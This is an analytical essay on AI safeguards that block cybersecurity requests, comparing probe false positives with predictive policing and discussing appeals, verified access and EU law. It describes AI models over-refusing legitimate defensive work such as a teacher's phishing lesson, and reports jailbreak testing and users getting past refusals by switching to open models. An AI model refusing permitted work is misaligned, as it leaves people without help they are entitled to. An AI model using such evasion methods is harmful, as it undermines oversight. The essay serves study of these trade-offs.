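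There is decent evidence that some defenders are switching AI models when one refuses to help. Hugging Face did so during an attack. Fifteen security vendors formed the Agentic SOC Alliance in July and have proposed a design that lets a security team swap one model for another after a refusal. Teams may also want several models because each can miss flaws that others find. TechTarget also describes tests by Palo Alto Networks in which no single model found more than 40% of the flaws, and different models found different ones. These accounts don't include how many teams switched, or how many would have switched without the refusals.

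The claim about attackers matters more for the ethics, because it affects how much harm a refusal prevents. If all refused attackers got equally good help from an open model, refusing would prevent no harm. If nine out of ten did, a harm of 999 would count as only about 100 in the earlier rule, and the chance of harm needed to justify a refusal would rise from 0.1% to about 1%.

The two halves of the complaint also weaken each other. If open models are as good as commercial ones, a refused defender can use them too, and the main burden is the time and skill needed to set them up. If open models are worse, blocking leaves the defender with a weaker model, but it does the same to an attacker who would have preferred the stronger one. Blocking does the most harm to defenders who can't run their own models and need an answer quickly, and is most useful against attackers who need something that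 open models can't yet do.

Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning in its policy for Fable 5. It aims to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and considers help with flaws that many models can find to be beneficial. The wide safety margin also blocks some of that beneficial help. As open models improve, the same principle should require Anthropic to unblock more. Otherwise, restrictions that once kept something from attackers will only inconvenience people who follow the rules.

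Anthropic's main reply to its critics is that Fable 5 could do serious damage without safeguards. In its tests, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner applied any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. Most people using its chat product get that answer, but developers who reach the model through their own software get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on.

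These results are good evidence that the safeguards make Fable 5 harder to misuse. They don't measure how many attacks were prevented, because the testers were not criminals and a blocked criminal may go elsewhere. They also don't justify refusing requests that Anthropic itself classes as benign, since a narrower safety margin might have stopped nearly as many attackers. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so it already has the records needed to estimate how many blocks affected ordinary defensive work.

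## Evidence and critiques from predictive policing

Records of blocked outputs can mislead a company if they mostly cover users it was already monitoring closely. Police departments have had similar trouble with predictive policing, which uses statistics to forecast crime so that officers can act before it happens. Some systems forecast places, such as the city blocks most likely to have a burglary during the next shift. Others score people on their chance of shooting someone or being shot. Sending more officers to a city block is a bit like checking every conversation about malware more carefully, whereas scoring a person is closer to putting a risk label on an account.

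### Forecasting places

The best-known place-based system was PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. It treated crimes somewhat like earthquakes, each of which can set off aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in one block at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the block's long-run rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier crimes in the same block. The constant θ sets how many further crimes each crime tends to trigger, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades.

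They tested this model on 510 days in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day the software and a human crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map, each 150 metres square, for officers to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided which map the officers got, and they didn't know there were two kinds. The software's boxes contained 4.2% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on the days officers got its map, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' boxes on the other days. The boxes covered no more than about 1.3% of any division's land, so both methods did better than chance.

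The evidence that the software reduced crime is weaker. On the software's days, every extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that would mean 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a drop of 7.4%. On the analysts' days, the association was about half as strong and not statistically significant. But the experiment randomized only which map officers used, not how long they patrolled. Officers went to the boxes when other calls left them free, so a quiet day could produce both more patrol and less crime. A direct comparison of the two kinds of day is less encouraging. In the Foothill division, which had 62 of each, there were 346 crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analysts'.

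Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, later acknowledged that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the software had reduced crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, still rates the program "Promising" based on that comparison. Brantingham and Mohler, two of the trial's researchers, co-founded PredPol. The trial is good evidence that software can forecast where people will report crimes, but software can forecast well without preventing harm. Similarly, a probe may rank requests well but prevent little harm if it mostly stops people who can get the answer elsewhere.

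Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to look for racial bias. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the software's days and the analysts' days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the software's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, but more crime happened there too. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions. In the third, they were lower in the software's boxes (8.5%) than in the analysts' (14.9%).

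This result suggests that the software didn't make policing more unequal than it already was. It can't show that either method was fair, because software that copied a bias in the analysts' maps would produce the same result. The data also left out stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest. A company's comparison of its probe with its old text classifier would be limited in the same way, because even if the probe blocked outputs for security analysts no more often than the classifier did, both might block them too often.

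### A city that ignored its forecasts

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examines Plainfield, New Jersey, which bought PredPol's software but hardly used it. Officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 locations the software marked between February and December 2018, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. The patrols therefore can't have prevented many of the crimes it forecast. Plainfield unintentionally ran a test similar to Anthropic's, in which the company logged its safeguard's decisions for a month without acting on them.

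Excluding the visited locations left 23,631 predictions. Fewer than 100 matched the type, place and shift of a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722 predictions) and 0.1% for burglary. The software predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered. It could hardly have had a high success rate, because it made about 80 predictions a day and, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), residents and police never reported more than 22 crimes of any kind in one day.

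The Markup's description of the software's success rate in Plainfield as slightly better than throwing darts at a map seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and the analysis counted a match anywhere in a 600-foot square. A square placed at random would have matched a reported robbery or assault about 0.05% of the time, so the software did roughly ten times better than chance. An officer who knew the city's trouble spots would also have done better than chance. Because victims report fewer than half of violent crimes, the software's true success rate may have been higher, though still very low.

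A forecast can contain real information and still be wrong 994 times in 1,000. It may still help police choose between two patrol routes that take equally long, but it is far too inaccurate to justify searching whoever is at the predicted location. Similarly, a flag on an AI's internal computation that justifies a second check may not justify a refusal.

### Records of where police looked

Police records contain the crimes that residents report and the crimes that officers find, and officers mostly find crimes where they patrol. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Because of past patrols, the records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. The police make 100 patrols a month and find a crime on 10% of patrols in either district. The table shows what happens to North's share of all recorded crime under two ways of assigning patrols.

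| Months | Patrols split in proportion to the records | All patrols sent to the district with more records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% (60 of 100) | 60% (60 of 100) |
| 1 | 60% (66 of 110) | 64% (70 of 110) |
| 5 | 60% (90 of 150) | 73% (110 of 150) |
| 10 | 60% (120 of 200) | 80% (160 of 200) |

An initial error in the crime records never goes away if police divide patrols between districts in proportion to recorded crime, and it grows if they send every patrol to the district that appears to have more crime. The error grows even though every recorded crime is real. Anyone who checked the forecasts against new records would think the forecasts were working well.

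*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically that allocating patrols in proportion to the crime they find can also concentrate them in one district, even if crime rates differ only slightly. In the paper's model, if patrols find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, and the software learns only from what patrols find, it eventually sends every patrol to the second district. A fair split, in proportion to the crime rates, would be about 48% to 52%.

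Reports from residents weaken this loop because they come from places that officers don't visit. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for how much they weaken it. With the same 10% and 11% rates, if residents' reports carry half the weight in the data, the first district ends up with 46% of patrols, close to its fair share. If they carry 5% of the weight, it gets 29%, and if they carry 1%, it gets 9%. Ensign and colleagues also show that a department can prevent the loop by adjusting the data before training the software on it, for example by giving a crime less weight if the software was very likely to send an officer to that district.

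In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, while the survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, the probability it gave to most crime happening in those places rose steadily.

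PredPol did not forecast drug crimes. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company explained that it excluded them because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Brantingham and colleagues add that its forecasts of burglary and car theft relied mainly on victims' reports. This is a good answer to the charge that PredPol worked this way in practice, although victims' willingness to call the police also varies. Lum, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, points out that the Oakland data were a version of the department's own crime reports. The experiment therefore shows how the algorithm responds to skewed records, but the amount of skew depends on the type of crime.

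### Probes trained on flagged traffic

An AI company could create a similar loop if it trained each new probe on what the old one had caught. Suppose a model handles a million exchanges with users working on computer security and a million with users working in finance, and 100 in each group are harmful. The old probe catches 90 of the harmful security exchanges but only 30 of the financial ones. If reviewers read only flagged exchanges and the company treats everything else as harmless, the next probe will be trained on three times as many security exchanges labelled harmful as financial ones, and on 80 harmful exchanges labelled harmless, 70 of them about finance. The new probe could then flag security work even more readily and miss even more fraud.

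In Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing, a patrol that finds nothing adds nothing to the records. By contrast, a reviewer who clears a flagged exchange creates a new harmless example. If a probe wrongly flagged 50,000 security exchanges and reviewers cleared them all, training on those exchanges would teach the next probe not to flag similar ones. This correction happens only if the company keeps the exchanges rather than deleting them to protect privacy. Asking the wrongly flagged users for permission to keep them seems a reasonable solution.

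The correction also fails if the reviewers share the probe's mistakes. A second check that relies partly on the probe's own score, as Anthropic's does, is therefore a poor source of labels for the next probe. Blocking early makes this worse because reviewers can then judge only the request.

So far this danger is theoretical. Alfano and colleagues used a model to label each passage according to a written policy, which is better than taking labels from an earlier probe's flags. However, a loop could still begin earlier, if a company used old flags to select the conversations for labelling. The best protection is to review a random sample of traffic that nothing has flagged. This would provide information about traffic nobody was checking, as residents' reports do for places the police weren't watching.

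The evidence that false positives fall unevenly is strongest for professions, since the probes discussed earlier tended to flag harmless questions about security and science. For languages and dialects, most of what researchers know comes from studies of classifiers that read text. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. The models had learned from human labellers who misread the dialect. Probes also learn from labels, and some react strongly to single words, so a similar bias is quite possible. A company could test for it by comparing flag rates for the same harmless requests written by native speakers of several languages and dialects.

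### Chicago's list of people

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander paid an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit any further crimes. Lum and Isaac report that McDaniel had not committed a crime and had no violent record. He was on a list of about 400 people whom software had identified as likely to be involved in violence.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of that list. The software was meant to estimate a person's chance of being murdered. It counted how many of the people arrested with them were later murdered, and how many of the people arrested with those co-arrestees were later murdered. In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. Saunders and colleagues compared them over the next year with similar people who had been left off.

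Being on the list made no detectable difference to anyone's chance of being killed or shot, but the people on it were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group, so it could easily be too high. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they had looked through the list for suspects. The list was meant to identify possible victims, but police came to use it to find culprits, partly because district commanders got almost no guidance on how to use it.

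The list also missed nearly everyone it was meant to protect, since only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on it. People on the list were killed at more than 200 times the rate of residents without a criminal record, but that was still only 0.7% of them. Later versions did better. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by one version were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

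The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a risk score by July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years got one, even for a non-violent offence, while someone who had been shot but never arrested did not. An arrest raised the score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. The department did not update the scores from August 2016 until January 2019, so people with no new arrests in that time kept their old scores.

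Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, although the department had confirmed only 16.3% as members. Staff told the inspectors that no outside agency could see the scores, but the sheriff's office, prosecutors and the mayor's office had all received some. A person whose score led to an official warning could face harsher charges if arrested again. The department shut the program down in November 2019.

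### Risk labels on accounts

Blocking a single answer is less like putting someone on Chicago's list than critics might suppose. A probe scores the current exchange and doesn't need the user's age, address or friends. If the teacher asks about phishing in the morning and photosynthesis in the afternoon, the first score need not affect the second. A refusal is also far milder than a police stop, which can frighten or humiliate someone and occasionally turns violent. Saunders and colleagues write that false positives matter little when the response is harmless and cheap but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive.

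A label that stays with an account, like the one behind GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusals for higher-risk users, is a much closer match. OpenAI announced these refusals on September 1, 2026, and said it had also given its monitoring systems more context for these users. This is sensible because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. But OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what puts an account in this group or how it gets out.

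OpenAI's developer guide gives more detail about a related system, which currently applies to suspicious biological or chemical activity. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, it gets errors and a warning email. If they continue, usually for another seven days, the organization loses access to the model. A school could therefore lose a tool for every pupil because of what a few of them typed. To avoid this, developers can attach a code to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the organization. This is better than penalizing people for what others in their organization typed. However, OpenAI reserves these individual blocks for violations it is highly confident about, and currently has no way to reverse them.

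Labeling accounts can widen the differences in a probe's false positive rates. Suppose a company labels an account as risky after three flags in 100 requests, and its probe has the false positive rates that Alfano and colleagues measured, which are ten times higher for security questions than for coding sessions. If the errors are independent, someone who asks 100 harmless security questions has a 93% chance of being labeled. That is nearly fifty times the chance for someone with 100 harmless coding sessions, which is about 2%.

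A label can then produce evidence that seems to confirm it. If the label lowers the threshold so that 15% of the analyst's harmless questions set off the probe, the next 100 questions will produce about 15 flags instead of six. The account now looks more dangerous, although the analyst is doing the same work. This is the same feedback loop as in the two districts, except that the extra flags all fall on one person.

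The inspector general's advice to Chicago suggests some precautions. The city failed to distinguish arrests from convictions, and a company would make a similar mistake if it counted every flag as a violation, including flags that a later check cleared. A company should count only confirmed violations, let old ones expire, limit which of its teams can see the label, and state what they may use it for. It should also be careful about sharing labels with other companies, which couldn't tell whether a label came from a confirmed attack or a run of false positives.

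### Statistics about people like you

Even an accurate label might wrong the person who gets it. In "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a taxi that forces a driver off the road at night. The driver can't tell whose taxi it was, but one company, Red Cab, runs six of every ten taxis in town. Red Cab was more likely than not responsible, yet it seems wrong to make the company pay on that basis alone. Thomson attributes this to the lack of a suitable causal connection between Red Cab's market share and the accident. A witness's report that the taxi was red would have such a connection, because the taxi's color would have helped cause the report.

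David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer a different test in "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. If another company's green taxi had caused the crash, the witness would probably have reported green, but Red Cab would still have run 60% of the taxis. They argue that courts have reason to care about sensitivity because convicting people for belonging to a group in which most members are guilty would leave each member with little to gain by staying innocent.

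A probe's score does fairly well on both tests as evidence about a request, because the request caused the score and a different request would probably have produced a different one. It does badly as evidence about the user's purpose, since a fraudster could have sent the teacher's exact request and got the same score. A risk label that mostly reflects how often someone discusses malware has the same weakness. The label gives the analyst no reason to behave better, because the analyst is already behaving well and can avoid the label only by not asking about malware.

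One reply is that evidence which seems to be about an individual also relies on generalizations, as Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). People trust an eyewitness, for example, because eyewitnesses in similar conditions are usually right. On this view, a probe with a well-measured error rate might deserve more trust than a confident human reviewer. This reply is persuasive about accuracy, but it doesn't solve the problem of incentives.

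A better defence of blocking is that the objection concerns blame. Thomson's example is about making a company pay for something it may not have done. An AI company that refuses one answer as a precaution doesn't accuse the user, just as an insurer that charges young drivers more doesn't accuse them. This defence is harder to apply to a label that implies the user is probably an attacker, particularly if the label restricts unrelated work for months. Before applying such a label, the AI company should have evidence that an innocent user would have been unlikely to produce, such as a request to break into a named company's network followed by an attempt to do it.

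### The European ban

The European Union has written part of this objection into law. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The Act defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. Its preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the characteristics that should not be enough for such a prediction. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

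The ban would plausibly have covered Chicago's list, though the list also predicted who would become a victim. It generally doesn't cover forecasts like PredPol's, because they concern places rather than particular people.

A chatbot's refusal does not by itself fall under the ban either. A probe that scores an exchange estimates whether the request or the answer is harmful, and need not predict what any person will do. It also relies on what the user has just asked for, not on the user's background or personality. The model may withhold a recipe for nerve gas from everyone, including people who are under no suspicion.

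An account label could come closer to what the ban covers, because it is about a person, it lasts, and an automated system may infer it from months of behaviour. If the label is meant to predict that the user will commit a computer crime, the ban applies only if it relies solely on profiling. A label inferred from the user's country, working hours and interest in malware would be much more likely to fall under the ban than one based on an explicit request to attack a hospital, which has a factual basis in what the user did. Calling the label a safety score would not be enough to exempt the company.

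## Notice, appeal and verified access

Users can't contest a mistaken risk label on their account unless they know it exists, and they need to know when a safeguard has withheld an answer. Courts have long required governments to tell people about decisions that harm them and to hear their side. Those rules generally don't bind private AI companies, but many of the reasons for them apply to any organization that makes automated decisions about millions of people.

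### What a fair procedure needs

American law calls these requirements due process. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examines what happens to them when government software decides who loses health insurance, who owes child support and who may board a plane. Proper notice states what the agency is deciding, on what evidence and by what process. People also need reasons specific enough to answer, a real chance to answer them, an impartial reviewer, and a remedy that comes in time to be useful. For Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, courts have required a hearing before benefits stop.

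Nobody needs a court hearing over a sample phishing email. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court weighed the person's interest and the mistakes that extra procedure would prevent against what the procedure would cost. Citron objects that judging one case at a time gives the wrong result for software, because correcting a flaw once also benefits everyone the software judges later. On this view, investigating a flaw is worthwhile if

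N × r × L > F

where N is the number of future exchanges, r the share of them that the correction would save from wrongful refusal, L the loss from each such refusal, and F the cost of finding and fixing the flaw. Suppose the investigation costs $50,000 and a wrongful refusal costs a user $5. No single refusal could justify it. But if the correction spares 0.02% of the next 100 million exchanges, it prevents 20,000 refusals and $100,000 in losses. One teacher's complaint can therefore deserve far more work than the teacher's lesson is worth.

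A remedy after the fact can be enough when nobody could have foreseen the mistake. In one case Citron discusses, prison guards lost a prisoner's mail, and the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't have offered a hearing beforehand. Citron argues that software mistakes are different because officials can expect them. AI companies also know that their probes will make mistakes, so they shouldn't switch the probes on until they have a way to correct those mistakes.

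Even an impartial reviewer may trust a computer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Citron recommends training reviewers to expect mistakes and requiring them to explain in detail how much they relied on the system. A reviewer of a blocked answer could also read the conversation before seeing the probe's score.

Citron's example of the US government's "No Fly" list shows why organizations benefit from receiving complaints. If a terrorist got onto a plane, officials might well study the matching software and fix it, but they probably wouldn't if the software mistook a four-year-old for a terrorist. Similarly, an AI company will hear about a serious attack that its safeguards missed, but it may never hear about the teacher unless complaining is easy.

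### What the success of appeals can show

Social media companies have the most experience with appeals on this scale. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, received more than a million appeals in 2021. It published 20 decisions that year and overturned Meta in 14 of them. The Board picks difficult and important cases, so this 70% reversal rate is not an estimate of Meta's overall error rate or of a typical appeal's chance of success.

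Even a success rate for all appeals would be a poor measure of the mistakes that nobody appealed. If a company wrongly refuses 10,000 people, and 100 of them appeal and 60 win, the success rate is 60% but 9,940 mistakes remain. A low success rate could mean either that the system is accurate or that the reviewers defer to it. Appeals help find particular mistakes, but they can't replace a random sample of refusals.

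Someone reviewing a block based on a model's internal computation may have only the request, a score and the first part of an answer, whereas an Oversight Board member can read the post that Meta removed.

### Where internal blocking makes this harder

Notice is the easiest requirement to meet, but companies don't always meet it. In 2025 ChatGPT began moving conversations on sensitive subjects to a more cautious model. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn this off and found it hard to tell when a switch had happened. One called it "silent overrides, secret safety routers". OpenAI's Nick Turley replied that the switching was temporary and applied message by message. Those limits made the switching milder, but they didn't help users judge whether a disappointing answer came from the model they had chosen. The episode concerned emotional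 distress rather than computer security, and the complaints don't establish that a probe was involved. A company that switches users to a weaker model when a probe raises an alarm would also owe them notice.

Giving reasons is harder, because a probe doesn't produce any. Even if a company published the probe's 5,120 weights and the score, the teacher would still not know what to change. The company could instead say which policy the safeguard enforces, whether the request or the answer triggered it, and whether a second system checked the text and also flagged it. A text-based reviewer can identify the sentence it flagged, though the company should check that this sentence determined the decision.

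A more detailed block notice can help attackers. If the system showed its exact score, an attacker could change one word at a time and keep every change that lowered it. Even an attacker who learns only whether the request or the answer triggered the block knows which one to disguise. For a question about growing a dangerous virus, a company could reasonably give only the general subject and a way to appeal. It has much less reason to withhold details when the block concerns a phishing email.

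The chance to respond is also less useful when the disputed answer doesn't exist. The teacher can't show that the answer would have been harmless. They can only explain the lesson, and a fraudster could give an equally convincing explanation. A company can rerun the conversation for a reviewer if it kept a copy, but a company that has promised to keep no data may have nothing to review. OpenAI gives developers a machine-readable safety notice with a field for the reason, but the field can be empty.

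Speed may be the hardest requirement for an appeals process to meet. A teacher whose class starts in ten minutes can't wait for an appeal, and an analyst watching an intruder move through a hospital's network has even less time. A fair decision three days later would correct the record but come too late to help either of them.

### What OpenAI tells people it has blocked

OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, tells users that a notice about extra checks does not by itself mean they broke the rules, which helps keep a block from feeling like an accusation. It advises users whose content can't be shown to compare the request with OpenAI's policies and, if the policies allow it, try again with a narrower question that focuses on defence and leaves out unnecessary details of the attack.

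This advice helps a user whose first question was too broad. It is less useful to the teacher, who needs the email to be convincing, or to the analyst, who can't examine an exploit without its details.

A user who thinks the block was a mistake can click a thumbs-down button. OpenAI says this feedback helps improve its systems, but it warned in an earlier version of the page that feedback doesn't immediately lift extra checks on an account. If a clearly harmless or authorized request is blocked repeatedly, the user can write to Support with the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. OpenAI doesn't promise on the page to reply by a particular time or to have a person review the case, so this is closer to a complaint process than an appeal.

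OpenAI lets users appeal an account warning, suspension or closure, normally through a link in the email that announces it. Offering more protection when more is at stake makes sense. But a user who gets twenty wrongful refusals and no warning has no such appeal, even if the refusals together do more damage than a short suspension would.

The rules for developers are less consistent. When OpenAI detects suspicious computer security activity, it may block one user of a developer's product after human review and warnings. The block lasts seven days, and OpenAI tells anyone who needs access back sooner to contact Support. But OpenAI has no way to reverse its blocks on individual users for suspicious biological or chemical activity, even though these last longer. OpenAI requires high confidence before imposing these blocks, which reduces mistakes but doesn't help someone who is blocked by mistake.

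### Getting verified in advance

Trusted access programs try to verify who a user is before a block happens. OpenAI's program is Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of the Daybreak product line. Its lower tier is Daybreak Blue, and its higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for organizations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The table compares what each company asks of an individual.

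| | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Anthropic's Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults on an eligible paid plan, in some regions | People on a paid plan who do security work |
| Identity check | Government ID | Physical photo ID, possibly a live selfie |
| Login | Two secure methods, including a hardware key | Multi-factor login, with stricter rules from December 15, 2026 |
| Target waiting time | None given in its guides | Two days |
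| Data | Approval doesn't include zero data retention | Users must accept data retention, with limited exceptions |
| After a rejection | Another attempt if the system offers one | A new application after seven days |

Anthropic's process has become faster. In October it was aiming to decide within seven business days, so earlier complaints about the wait may be out of date. The objection to handing over documents still applies. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic staff can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes OpenAI's program as using a government ID check and know-your-customer checks, which banks also run on new clients.

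Requiring a hardware key, a small device that proves the user is present at login, is reasonable because a thief who took over a verified account would also get its looser safeguards. But OpenAI warns that users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may permanently lose the account.

Approval doesn't remove every block. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but approved individuals normally still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and all GPT-6.2 models. People working alone therefore mostly can't get the large gains that OpenAI measured for Astra with this kind of access. Anthropic also warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks on permitted work.

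When verification fails, the applicant may learn very little about why. OpenAI's Support staff cannot overrule the result or describe the checks behind it. In a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported failing OpenAI's verification repeatedly after Anthropic had approved them instantly. A teammate got through after trying several devices. OpenAI replied that the process did not support retries or appeals, though its current guide allows some retries.

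OpenAI has also removed some Daybreak Blue users' access by mistake, because of a technical fault. It acknowledged the fault, apologized and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one of them reports being found ineligible on reapplying, after more than a month of approved use. Two users' reports aren't enough to tell how often verification fails. But OpenAI caused the second user's loss of access, so it would have been fairer to restore it while checking again.

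An independent teacher could meet most of the formal requirements by paying for a plan, buying a key and showing a passport, but might find it harder to describe the work in a way that qualifies. Defense Access covers tasks such as incident response and malware analysis, normally for the applicant's own organization, and Daybreak Blue has a similar list. A phishing lesson doesn't clearly fit either list. Individual approval also covers only the teacher, so the ordinary safeguards would still apply to pupils who repeated the exercise on their own accounts.

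A university student with no professional record may still get access. Anthropic asks individuals applying for Defense Access to describe their security work, but doesn't list certificates as a requirement. Bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards, are eligible, and a student can become one. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18, which excludes most school pupils.

Students have a harder time getting approved for penetration testing because both companies reserve that access for organizations. Universities can apply to Anthropic as organizations, but an in-house team seeking this access must name its leader, show that someone authorizes each test, and provide evidence such as security certificates or published work. A class of beginners probably wouldn't have these ready, as a professional team would. The requirements are defensible for a tool that can write working attacks,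 but they favour students at universities with established security teams.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains much of what a fair procedure needs, but it was written mainly for services that carry what users post. Under Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a hosting service must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts users because information they provided is illegal or breaks its terms. These restrictions include hiding a user's content and suspending an account. The statement must also explain the facts the service relied on, any use of automation and how users can challenge the decision.

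A chatbot that stores people's conversations arguably counts as a hosting service. But an answer the model never finished isn't information the user provided, so withholding it doesn't hide the user's content. The user could argue that the company partly suspended the service because of the user's request, which is information the user provided. That argument is plausible if the user lost access for a week, but strained if the model only refused to write one email. It is weaker still if the probe reacted to what the model was writing rather than to the request.

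Articles 20 and 21 go further, but they apply only to online platforms, which spread users' information to the public. Article 20 requires platforms to offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision, and they may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, but that body cannot bind the platform and normally has 90 days to decide, which is too long for someone who needs an answer this week. A private chatbot conversation isn't spread to the public, so these articles probably don't cover the refusal the teacher received. They might cover the removal of a custom chatbot that the teacher had published for others to use.

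ChatGPT's new legal status doesn't close this gap. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that it is still unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately, but argue that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway as a system related to search.

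None of these duties lets the teacher appeal. They could help indirectly, because approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. If wrongful refusals kept many people from lawful information, a researcher could plausibly argue that these refusals were a systemic risk and ask for the missing figures on how often they happen.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a closer fit in some ways. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

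In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if someone else relies heavily on the score. A company therefore couldn't necessarily escape Article 22 by calling a probe's score advice to another system. In 2025 the court added that people affected by such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It held that a complex formula is not enough, so a list of a probe's 5,120 weights presumably wouldn't be either.

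The main obstacle is that the decision must affect the person seriously enough. Being refused one phishing email hardly compares with being refused a loan, but losing access for several months to a tool the analyst's job depends on might, especially if the company acted on automated flags alone. European law therefore offers more to someone whose account is suspended than to someone whose answer is withheld, although a long series of wrongful refusals can have much the same effect as a suspension.

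### Four remedies for one phishing lesson

Suppose the teacher asks on Monday evening for the sample email, to use in a lesson on Tuesday morning, and the system refuses. The table compares four ways a company could correct the refusal.

| Remedy | Speed | Privacy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry on a weaker model | Seconds | No new human reader | The answer is too weak, or still helps an attacker |
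| Second automated review | Seconds to minutes | Another system reads the conversation | It repeats the first mistake |
| Human review | Hours to days | A stranger reads the conversation | It comes too late, or the reviewer defers to the system |
| Verification in advance | Days beforehand, then no wait | The company or its contractor holds identity documents | Someone misuses or steals a trusted account |

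A button that retries the request on a weaker model would probably solve the teacher's problem within a minute. A fraudster could use the same button, but would gain little beyond what weak models already provide. OpenAI's help page described such a button in June 2026, but the July version no longer mentions it. If a company offers no alternative, users may find one elsewhere. The engineer techtipsy, whose work Claude had blocked, used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on European servers, to confirm the flaw and help fix it, and Anthropic's safeguards did not apply there.

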